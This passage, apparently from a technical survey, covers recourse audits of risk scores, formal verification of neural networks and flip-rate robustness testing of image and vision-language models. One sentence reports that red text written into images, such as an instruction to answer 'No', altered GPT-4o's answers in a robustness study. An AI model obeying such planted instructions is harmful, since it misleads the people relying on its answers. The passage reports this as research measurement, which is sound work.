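The region method needs only the model's weights and a list of rules, so an outsider can apply it to a published score without access to anyone's records. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a risk assessment instrument that Pennsylvania developed for criminal sentencing. The instrument assigns each offender points based on 37 features, including age and gender, and classifies totals below 5 as low-risk.

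Their rules held age and gender fixed but let everything else change, including past and current convictions, as long as the features stayed consistent with each other. This tests whether age and gender alone can rule out a low-risk result. It isn't a test of recourse in the usual sense, because no defendant can erase a conviction. The search found two confined regions. Lawless and colleagues give men aged 21 to 25 as an example, while Cheon and colleagues say the finding applies to every male defendant under 21.

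The audit shows that the score never classifies these defendants as low-risk, which is weaker than Cheon and colleagues' further claim that the score predicts they will reoffend. The finding is still serious, because a man in one of these groups would not be classified as low-risk even with the least incriminating record the instrument allows. According to Cheon and colleagues, outside experts had audited the score periodically without noticing this.

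### Tracing a fixed prediction to its cause

A developer who learns that a prediction is fixed will want to know which rule is responsible. Cheon and colleagues relax or remove one rule at a time and measure how much responsiveness changes:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho_{\text{relaxed}}(x) - \rho(x).$$

Suppose that "applied before" could return to "no" for the 42 people in the small loan example. Each would then have two reachable inputs, one of which leads to approval, so $\rho(x)$ would rise from 0 to 0.5 if both were equally likely. Relaxing the rule on age would have the same effect. But if the model approved only first-time applicants under 60, relaxing either rule alone would leave $\rho(x)$ at 0, and a developer might wrongly conclude that neither rule mattered, so it is worth relaxing pairs of rules too.

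Cheon and colleagues used this method on models that predict whether someone will be rearrested within three years of release. The data describes 29,400 New York State defendants by 14 features each. As in the Pennsylvania audit, they wanted to know whether a clean record would change the prediction. They let the counts of past arrests and offences fall, let participation in programmes rise, and held demographic and sentence-related features fixed.

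The paper reports that 17.3% of the defendants predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions, but the denominator appears to be wrong. Its analysis of causes covers 5,084 people with fixed predictions, which is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants. The share among those predicted to reoffend must be higher, unless the model predicted that everyone would reoffend.

"Fixed" also has a looser meaning here than in an enumeration. Cheon and colleagues tested only whether $\rho(x)$ was below a threshold, which the main text gives as 0.01. Even at that threshold, the test could classify the earlier defendant's prediction as fixed even though clearing her record would change it. A more direct check would query the model with her record cleared, once for each possible level of programme participation.

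Letting age at release and drug abuse change raised responsiveness the most and made most of the fixed predictions changeable. Cheon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on these features rather than on criminal history, and that removing them would largely solve the problem. The evidence supports the first conclusion well but doesn't establish the second, because a model retrained without age could put more weight on features correlated with age.

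The result for drug abuse also gives a reviewer reason to question the rule that this feature cannot change, since people do stop abusing drugs. If the interaction model allowed it to change, many of the 5,084 predictions would no longer count as fixed.

### Telling a person which change would help

An applicant with recourse still has to find out what to change. In the United States, lenders must give people the principal reasons for a denial, and the consumer finance regulator recommends listing up to four. Lenders often choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A feature with a high score can still be useless to the applicant, because she can't change it or because changing it wouldn't lead to approval.

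*Feature Responsiveness Scores* proposes ranking features by how often a change to one of them succeeds. The score for feature $j$ is

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big[f(x + a) = \text{target} \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\big].$$

In this formula, $A_j(x)$ contains the possible changes to feature $j$, together with their downstream effects on other features. In the paper's example, a model denies a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. The score for having a guarantor is 1 because adding one always leads to approval, and the score for age is 0 because she can't change it.

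On HELOC, 41.0% of the applicants whom logistic regression denied could get approved by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change several at once, and the remaining 22.2% had fixed predictions. SHAP failed to list any feature with a score above zero for 77.3% of denied applicants, and LIME failed for 92.7%.

These failure rates include the 59.0% of applicants whose prediction would not change if they changed any single feature, so no method could have listed a responsive feature for them. Among applicants with a responsive feature, SHAP listed at least one for 55%, and LIME for 18%. Excluding features that nobody can change raised these figures to 72% for SHAP and 57% for LIME. The new method lists only responsive features because it is designed to leave out those that score zero.

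Telling someone to change a responsive feature can still be poor advice, because the score doesn't indicate how far to change it or in which direction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* describes an applicant with a monthly income of \$4,100 for whom changing income would lead to approval only if it *fell* by at least \$581. Someone who saw "income" on a denial letter would probably try to earn more, so the letter should state the values that would work.

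The score also serves only one purpose of a denial letter. Reasons can also help people spot errors in their records or evidence of discrimination. If a model denied someone mainly because of her age, a letter that lists only features she can change would hide this from her. A lender could list both the main causes of the decision and the changes that would help. For fixed predictions, the paper suggests withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. But the applicant also needs to know that she cannot change the prediction, so that she can apply elsewhere or contest the decision.

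### When a fixed prediction is unfair

A proof that a prediction is fixed holds only under its rules for how a person's inputs can change. Some of the rules Kothari and colleagues use are open to dispute, though they call them indisputable. Their rules for the German data don't let applicants change the amount or length of the loan, their job or their housing. An applicant whom the model would approve for a smaller loan could therefore count as having a fixed prediction. That is reasonable if the question is whether she can get this particular loan, but it doesn't show that she has no access to credit.

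When people disagree about a rule, Kothari and colleagues recommend repeating the check with only the rules that everyone accepts. Dropping the disputed rules can add possible changes but can't remove any, so if the prediction is still fixed without them, it is fixed whether or not those rules are correct.

Personal limits can only shrink a person's options, so at least 22.2% of denied HELOC applicants have fixed predictions, as long as the rules apply to everyone. Such an audit can therefore detect harm but can't rule it out.

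For content moderation, the conclusions are reversed because a fixed prediction is the safe result. If a bot can't escape detection even under rules that also allow changes no operator could make, it can't escape in practice either, so the result certifies that the detector is safe against the changes those rules allow. If the bot can escape, the result may be a false alarm, because the change that worked might be one that no operator could make. To claim that a detector is vulnerable, the tester has to show that operators can make the change.

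Even in lending, a fixed refusal can be justified. A lender that may not lend to minors should refuse a 16-year-old whatever she does this year. The 42 people in the small example are a harder case, because approving them would mean making 27 loans that fail along with 15 that succeed. Kothari and colleagues argue that society may want to protect access to credit even at a cost, on grounds of equal opportunity. They also make a practical argument that is harder for a lender to dismiss. Lenders learn who repays only from the people they approve, so if a model always refuses a group, its members can never produce the evidence that would show the refusals are mistaken.

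A decision can be unfair even if the person has recourse. The applicant who would be approved if he earned \$581 less has recourse by definition, so an audit that looked only for fixed predictions would not flag his case.

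## Bounding a neural network's output over a range of inputs

A tester can't list every reachable input when each input has thousands of continuous features, as an image does. If she can read a neural network's parameters, she can calculate lower and upper limits on its output that hold for every input in a range. These limits bound the largest possible change in the output over that range. If the sign of the output score determines the decision and both limits have the same sign, they also prove that the decision can't change within the range.

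### Lipschitz constants

The simplest limit is a cap on how steeply the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a model $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Suppose a lender approves applicants with positive scores, an applicant's score is 2, and $L$ is 4. An input change smaller than 0.5 moves the score by less than 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the score stays positive and the lender still approves the applicant. In general, the score keeps its sign under any change smaller than $|f(x)|/L$. For a classifier, the tester applies the same rule to the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score.

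The hard part is finding $L$. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. The cheap alternative is to cap each layer separately and multiply the caps, but the result is usually far too high. A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows why:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad f(x) = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3.$$

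ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. If neither input changes by more than $r$, each hidden unit changes by at most $2r$, so the output changes by at most $4r$. Multiplying the layers' caps therefore gives a constant of 4 when we measure distance by the largest change to either input. The true constant is 2. The output can't change by $4r$ because $x_1$ would have to rise to raise $h_1$ by the full $2r$ and fall to lower $h_2$ by the full $2r$. In a ten-layer network, overestimating each layer by 50% would make the product 58 times too large.

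Even the exact constant often gives too loose a bound, because it reflects the steepest slope anywhere, even if that is far from the input in question. At the input (−1, 0), both hidden units are zero, and they stay at zero unless either coordinate changes by more than 0.5. The output therefore stays at 0.3 within this range, but the global constant of 2 guarantees that it stays positive only for changes smaller than 0.15.

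A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only a region around the input, and here it would be zero. Xu and Sivaranjani calculate upper bounds on local constants by solving a series of small optimisation problems, so the compute grows only in proportion to the network's depth. When the region is small, their bounds are close to the actual slope at its centre. The guarantee applies only within the region, so if a constant is valid within a distance of 0.3 and the formula gives a safe distance of 0.8, the tester has proved safety only up to 0.3.

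She could also estimate the constant by sampling slopes at random inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the estimates from one such method as often tight but not formally certified. If the sample misses the steepest slope, the estimate may be too low and the calculated safe distance too large.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Instead of relying on one number for the slope, the tester can follow a range of inputs through the network. Take all inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0), so that $x_1$ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are then between 0.8 and 1.2, and so are $h_1$ and $h_2$. Interval bounds combine the extremes of each unit:

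$$0.8 - 1.2 + 0.3 = -0.1 \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1.2 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7.$$

These limits are correct, but they don't determine the sign. The lower limit is also unattainable, because $h_1 = 0.8$ requires $x_1 = 0.9$ while $h_2 = 1.2$ requires $x_1 = 1.1$. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and note that, for complex functions, it can make intervals far too wide.

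Linear relaxation avoids much of this by expressing each unit as a formula in the inputs. Since both sums are positive throughout the range, $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Subtracting them cancels $x_1$:

$$f(x) = 0.3 - 2x_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0.1 \le f(x) \le 0.5.$$

This proves that the output stays positive and changes by at most 0.2. Weng and colleagues find the largest radius they can prove by repeatedly halving the interval between a radius where the proof succeeds and one where it fails. For this network, interval bounds prove that the output stays positive for any radius below 0.075, and linear relaxation proves it for any radius below 0.15. The second limit can't be improved, because the output is zero at (1, 0.15).

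If a unit's sum $z$ can be negative or positive, ReLU has a kink inside the range and no single linear formula is exact. The tester then encloses it between two straight lines. When $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives linear lower and upper bounds on the output, and their extremes over the range are easy to calculate. The bounds are looser where the lines leave a gap, so some tools adjust $\alpha$ for each unit to tighten them.

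For example, let $x_1$ take any value from −1 to 1, with $x_2$ still between −0.1 and 0.1. Both sums now run from −1.1 to 1.1. Interval bounds allow an output as low as −0.8. The best relaxation uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and gives $f(x) \ge -x_2 - 0.25$, so its lower bound over the whole range is −0.35. Neither method proves that the output stays positive.

### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose, branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the wider range, it is enough to split on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$:

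- If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and the output is $h_1 + 0.3$, which is at least 0.3.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, then $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Since $h_1$ is never less than $x_1 - x_2$, the output is at least $0.3 - 2x_2$, and therefore at least 0.1.

The output is positive in both cases, so it is positive over the whole range. The table compares the lower limits.

| Range of inputs | Intervals | Linear relaxation | After one split | True minimum |
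|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.1 | not needed | 0.1 |
| $x_1$ from −1 to 1, $x_2$ within 0.1 of 0 | −0.8 | −0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units could lead to more than a billion cases. Verification tools therefore drop a case as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property, choose the splits that tighten the bounds most, and process many cases at once on graphics processors. For a network with only a few inputs, they may split the input range into smaller boxes instead. Many tools also begin with a quick search for an input that breaks the property, since one counterexample disproves it. If a tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before time runs out, it reports "unknown".

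### Complete solvers

Szász and colleagues define a verifier as *sound* if everything it reports as proven is true, and as *complete* if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds and a single linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound becomes complete for ReLU networks if it continues until no unit is undecided, because each remaining case is a linear problem that standard methods solve exactly.

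Another approach is to give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program can represent a ReLU unit exactly with a yes/no variable $\delta$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\delta, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$ these inequalities force $h = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $h = 0$. The solver then minimises the output over the input range, and for both ranges in the table it would return 0.1. The tester can add rules from an interaction model to the same program, so that the proof doesn't fail because of a combination of features no applicant could have.

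Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat the task as a logic problem. They look for an input in the range that makes the output zero or negative, and if they prove that none exists, the property holds. Reluplex, from 2017, is a well-known SMT solver for ReLU networks. A standard test of such tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions under a limit of 116 seconds per question.

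### Tree ensembles

Models such as XGBoost and random forests need a different calculation because their outputs jump at thresholds, and so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Each final branch, or leaf, of a decision tree returns a constant for a box-shaped region of inputs. To find a single tree's lowest output over a range, the tester only has to check the leaves whose boxes overlap the range.

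With many trees, adding up each tree's lowest output gives a valid lower limit, but it has the same weakness as interval bounds. Suppose an applicant's income is between \$38,000 and \$48,000. One tree returns 1 for incomes of at least \$40,000 and −1 for lower ones. Another returns 2 for incomes below \$45,000 and 0 for the rest. The separate minima add up to −1, but no income produces both, because the first requires an income below \$40,000 and the second requires at least \$45,000. The actual total is 3 for incomes from \$40,000 up to \$45,000 and 1 elsewhere in the range, so it is always positive.

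An exact method considers only combinations of leaves that can occur together. This is easy to check because a set of boxes has a point in common whenever every pair overlaps, so the search can discard a combination as soon as two of its leaves conflict. The number of combinations may still be very large, and exact verification of large ensembles is also NP-hard. A compromise that takes less computation is to find the exact minimum for small groups of trees and add the results, which gives a bound at least as tight as treating each tree separately.

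### What current tools can prove

The best evidence on neural network verifiers comes from an annual competition that runs them on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

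In 1,182 of the solved cases, the tool found a counterexample to the property, so "solved" doesn't mean that the network behaved well. The problems ranged widely in difficulty, as these examples show.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tool had to settle | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether turn advice meets safety rules | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Whether all points in a box of encoded sentences get the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
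| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Whether small pixel changes alter the class | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether pixel changes of up to 1/255 alter the class | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values alter the class | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. All the problems on the largest network were solved, but there were only 18, and some changed only a single pixel. The transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters but were much harder, partly because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. They were also shallow and had been simplified for the benchmark, so these results are weak evidence about language models with billions of parameters. The 94% isn't a typical success rate, because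 the tiny sentence classifiers supplied almost a third of the problems and some image benchmarks excluded images that a simple method could already verify.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that serves as a baseline, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without branching. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. Its lack of branching probably explains much of the difference from other tools, but it also ran without a graphics processor.

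Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 such answers, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals combine false proofs with claimed violations that the tool failed to demonstrate, although a false proof is much worse for a safety case.

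The competition's organisers also can't detect every false proof. They usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, the tool SobolBox samples and optimises, then reports a property as proven if its search suggests that no violation exists. Its developer says these answers are unsound, but the competition counted 204 of them as correct.

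The results for the vision transformers raise a similar doubt. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT solved only 49 of 200 problems. It may have a better method for transformers, but an error couldn't be detected on this benchmark, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Two other benchmarks help to catch false proofs. One contains counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks, and the other encodes logical formulas whose answers the designers know in advance.

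Someone who relies on a proof should therefore run a second, independently written verifier and also search directly for inputs that violate the property. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, even though its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. In the long term, a better solution is for verifiers to output certificates, such as the multipliers that certify a confined box, that a small, simple program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a goal for future competitions.

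### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof applies to a mathematical function, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds numbers. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on different runs.

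Szász and colleagues showed that someone can exploit these differences to build a network that passes verification but misclassifies nearly every input on certain hardware or software. Every verifier they tested missed at least one such network. A tester can guard against ordinary rounding in an honestly built network by requiring the output to stay some distance above zero, but this doesn't protect against a malicious supplier. Szász and colleagues suggest making the deployed calculation deterministic and having the proof follow its exact precision and order of operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests instead using quantized networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic.

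Software often transforms the input before the network receives it, and the proof covers only what happens afterwards. Suppose a lender's software divides income by its standard deviation of \$20,000. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 in the network's input then covers changes in income of up to \$2,000. If the software also rounds income or fills in missing values, a small change in the application may cause a larger change in what the network receives.

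This problem is worse for the sentence classifiers in the competition. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the encodings of a set of generated rewordings. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the encoding model.

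Sometimes the verified network differs from the one in use. For example, a benchmark on database software replaced a chain of small networks with one larger network because verification tools had difficulty handling the step that chooses between the small ones.

The range of inputs may also fail to describe changes that really happen. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier tolerates camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Its designers convert each movement into separate limits for every pixel, so the range includes images that no camera position could produce. It also leaves out the images the camera would capture if the robot moved by a centimetre. Another benchmark, on power grids, changes electricity demand in ways that its designers admit don't exactly match physical laws.

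### Whether worst-case proofs are too strict

Weng and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis can be too conservative when the tester knows how the noise is distributed. Starting from the input (1, 0), the small network's output becomes negative when $x_2$ rises above 0.15, so its sign cannot be guaranteed within a radius of 0.2. But if $x_2$ varies only through normally distributed sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the sign changes about once in 3.5 million readings, and the lack of a guarantee would be a poor reason to reject the network.

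The objection does not hold if an attacker controls $x_2$ and can set it to 0.16. Even with an attacker, a counterexample matters only if the attacker can produce it. In the sentence benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties. Each one is a list of numbers that the network misclassifies, but an attacker who can only type sentences may be unable to produce it.

Loose bounds are another reason proof methods are strict, but a smaller one than it may seem. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to be easy to verify, which classifies 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct for 66.0% of the photographs and ran out of time on another 6.6%. For at least 10.9% of them, then, a change within that range makes a correct answer wrong.

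A tester can run an attack alongside the proof to see how much of the strictness comes from the method. Wang and colleagues describe verification as giving a lower bound on robustness and attacks as giving an upper bound. If interval bounds prove the small network safe up to 0.075 and an attack succeeds at 0.16, the true limit lies between them. A wide gap is a reason to try a tighter method before changing the network.

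## Measuring the effect of routine variation in images and clinical data

Images from a hospital scanner or factory camera vary with lighting, focus and position even when nobody is attacking the system. Operators can measure how often this variation changes the model's answer with the flip rate, which is the share of input changes after which the predicted class differs. The flip rate compares the model's new prediction with its earlier one, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct class.

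### Flip rates over a sequence of frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test of this kind called ImageNet-P. They started from photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object, and turned each one into ten sequences of more than 30 frames. In eight of the sequences, every frame slightly alters the one before. For example, the photograph slides sideways by one pixel at a time, or gets slightly brighter. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip rate is

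$$\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)}) \ne f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big].$$

The other two sequences add fresh random noise to the original photograph in every frame, so the formula compares each frame with the original instead of the previous frame.

The measured flip rate depends on which frames are compared. Suppose one model labels six frames A, A, A, B, B, B, and another labels them A, B, A, B, A, B. Comparing neighbouring frames gives flip rates of 20% and 100%, while comparing every later frame with the first gives 60% for both. The first method suits video, where a flickering label is itself a problem. The second is better for a clinic that takes one picture and wants to know whether another would have given the same result.

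Hendrycks and Dietterich call the formula above the "flip probability". They use "flip rate" for a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so the term is easy to misread. The table converts some of their flip rates for ResNet-50, a later network, back into flip probabilities.

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% |
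| Scaling | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Sideways shift | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |

On the relative scale, zoom blur looks like ResNet-50's worst problem of the five, but noise changes its answer three times as often.

### Shifts of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, used an even smaller change. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six downloaded networks, and compared each network's answers on pairs of images that differed by one pixel of position or size. They made the pairs in four ways:

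- cut a random square out of the photograph, then move the square by one pixel;
- shrink the photograph, place it on a black background, then move it by one pixel;
- do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from the photograph;
- leave the shrunken photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

People can't see the difference between the two images in a pair, but in some of these tests the networks' predictions changed nearly 30% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the test and the copy of the network. With one copy of ResNet-50, the prediction changed for 6% of the cut-out squares and 20% of the photographs on a black background. With another copy, from a different software package, the rates were 14% and 29%.

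This happens partly because these networks save computation by discarding values, for example by keeping only every second position in an intermediate grid. If a unit responds only when an edge is exactly centred, moving the image by one pixel can shift its response from a position the network keeps to one it discards.

### What recent models do

Newer studies test vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested such models on 27 altered versions of each image. When images were shifted sideways by up to 16 pixels, 8% of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer, and 19% of the images had at least one shift that did. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%.

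Their totals over all 27 changes are less useful as a measure of routine variation. At least one change altered GPT-4o's answer for 93% of the images, but the set included red text written across the picture, such as an instruction to answer "No". That text alone altered the answer for 92% of the images. The set also included 30-degree rotations, which can change the right answer to a question about direction.

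Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested two leading models from 2026 and two smaller open ones on physics questions with pictures. For each question, they sampled 15 changes in the picture's brightness, each equivalent to 37% to 57% more light or 27% to 36% less.

| Model | Correct on original images | Questions with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
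| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The last column gives the share of questions that flipped on at least one of their 15 draws, so the flip rate per change could be much lower. For GPT-5.5, that rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if each affected question flipped on only one draw, to 9.6%, if each flipped on every draw. For Claude Opus 4.8, the range is 1.4% to 21.7%. Some flips may also come from randomness in the models' replies, which repeat runs on the unchanged images would reveal.

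Even with these reservations, the two leading models had similar accuracy, and one had more than twice as many unstable questions as the other.

### Flip rate and error rate

A low flip rate is weak evidence of accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. A skin-lesion classifier that labels every lesion benign never flips. Models with the same accuracy can also have different flip rates. Suppose two models each classify 1,000 patients from a first image and a repeat image, with 90% accuracy each time. Model A makes the same mistakes both times, so its predictions never flip. Model B's mistakes on the repeat images are independent of its mistakes on the first images, so some of its predictions flip.

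| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Model B | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 18% |

If both images have an error rate of $e$, the flip rate can range from 0 to $2e$, because a flip requires at least one of the two answers to be wrong. The two kinds of error need different remedies. Taking three images and using the majority answer lowers model B's error rate from 10% to 2.8% but leaves model A's at 10%. A second image can also alert a doctor to one of model B's mistakes by producing a different answer, but model A will repeat its mistakes.

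A similar pair exists in practice. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned an image classifier to make it less sensitive to shifts. The original was 82.0% accurate and the redesigned version 81.8%. After a random shift by a whole number of pixels, the original changed its answer on 8.6% of images and the redesigned version on 0.5%. Pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other, which doesn't happen when a real camera moves. When the whole-pixel shift was chosen to do the most harm, accuracy was 70.9% for the original and 81.3% for the redesigned version.

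They also tested an older method that guarantees the same answer after any whole-pixel shift. Its flip rate was zero when the image moved by whole pixels, but 6.0% when it moved by half-pixel steps. Real cameras don't move in whole pixels, so a tester who tried only whole-pixel shifts would have been badly misled.

Comparing accuracy before and after a change can miss flipped predictions, because flips in opposite directions cancel. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) counts the two directions separately. On a hard set of exam-style questions called MMMU-Pro, mild image corruption turned 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right, averaged over the models tested. Accuracy fell by 0.42 points, although 3.9% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. The 3.9% excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

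### Measuring the same patient twice

Software made all the changes described so far, and it often makes the changes in tests on medical data too. Jung and colleagues tested the two open models on questions about X-rays, CT scans and other medical images after blurring the images, rotating them by up to 4 degrees or altering their contrast. Depending on the model and the type of change, between 38.5% and 63.0% of questions had at least one flip. These figures show that the models are unstable, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a second scan would change a result, because they count any flip over repeated draws and the researchers chose the size of the changes.

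In a test–retest study, staff image or measure the same patient twice, run the model on both results and compare its outputs. The interval has to be short enough that the disease can't have changed, which may mean minutes for a heart rhythm and days for a slow-growing tumour. The second measurement should repeat the whole procedure, so the patient gets off the table and lies down again, and the operator sets up the machine afresh. The study measures *repeatability* if the operator and machine stay the same, and *reproducibility* if either changes. Reproducibility is usually worse, and is closer to what happens when a patient is referred to another hospital.

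Suppose a study scans 200 patients twice with a model that flags suspected disease.

| | Flagged on second scan | Not flagged on second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on first scan | 30 | 7 |
| Not flagged on first scan | 5 | 158 |

The classification changed for 12 of the 200 patients, a flip rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. Many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

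$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two scans were unrelated but flagged the same numbers of patients, about 0.70. Kappa is therefore about 0.80. The table itself is more informative to a doctor than either figure, because it shows that 7 of the 37 patients flagged on the first scan, or 19%, were cleared by the second.

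When the model returns a score, the study should report how much the score moves. If $s_{i1}$ and $s_{i2}$ are the two scores for patient $i$, the within-patient standard deviation is

$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_{i1}-s_{i2})^2}.$$

If the measurement errors are roughly normal, 95% of repeat scores differ by less than $2.77\,\sigma_w$.

Repeated real measurements are better evidence than synthetic noise because the tester doesn't have to guess what varies. If a patient breathes in less deeply for her second chest X-ray, the apparent size of her heart and the brightness of her lungs change together, and a simulation that alters one thing at a time would miss this. A simulation can also be wrong, as it was for laboratory noise in the liver-transplant test.

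Repeat measurements are expensive, and a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, so studies that use them tend to be small. Even if the prediction flipped in none of 200 pairs, the true flip rate could be as high as 1.5%. These studies also can't easily separate the effect of the patient's posture from that of the machine. A sensible compromise is to measure the natural variation on a modest number of real pairs, then simulate variation of that size on thousands of images.

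### Why flips gather near the threshold

Suppose the model flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 0.20, and each patient's score varies around her average with a standard deviation of 0.03 across repeat measurements. If $q$ is the probability that one measurement gets her flagged, two measurements lead to different decisions with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| Patient's average score | Chance that two scans disagree |
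|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.21 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 0.1% |

When scores are spread evenly around the threshold, the overall flip rate is about 1.13 times the share of patients whose average score lies in a band of width $\sigma_w$ centred on the threshold. If 6% of patients have average scores between 0.185 and 0.215, the flip rate is about 6.8%. If the study had recruited mostly healthy volunteers and only 0.5% of them were in that band, the same model would have a flip rate of about 0.6%. A flip rate measured for one population or threshold therefore doesn't apply to another.

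With many classes, the gap between the two highest probabilities takes the place of the distance to the threshold, so Zhang and colleagues based their failure criterion on that gap.

The same pattern appears in the written answers of vision-language models. Jung and colleagues compared the tokens that the two open models preferred for original and altered images, given the same preceding text. The preferred token differed about 20% of the time when the top two candidates were within 0.3 of each other in probability, and about 0.25% of the time when the gap was larger.

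Cases where the model is confident need testing as well as borderline ones. Jung and colleagues found that a model's confidence on the original image hardly predicted whether its final answer would flip. One likely reason is that a long chain of reasoning includes many close choices, any of which can change where it leads. In an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifting a picture of butterflies by two pixels changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The probability of "yes" changed greatly, so the flip wasn't just a small change between two nearly tied answers.

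### What an average hides

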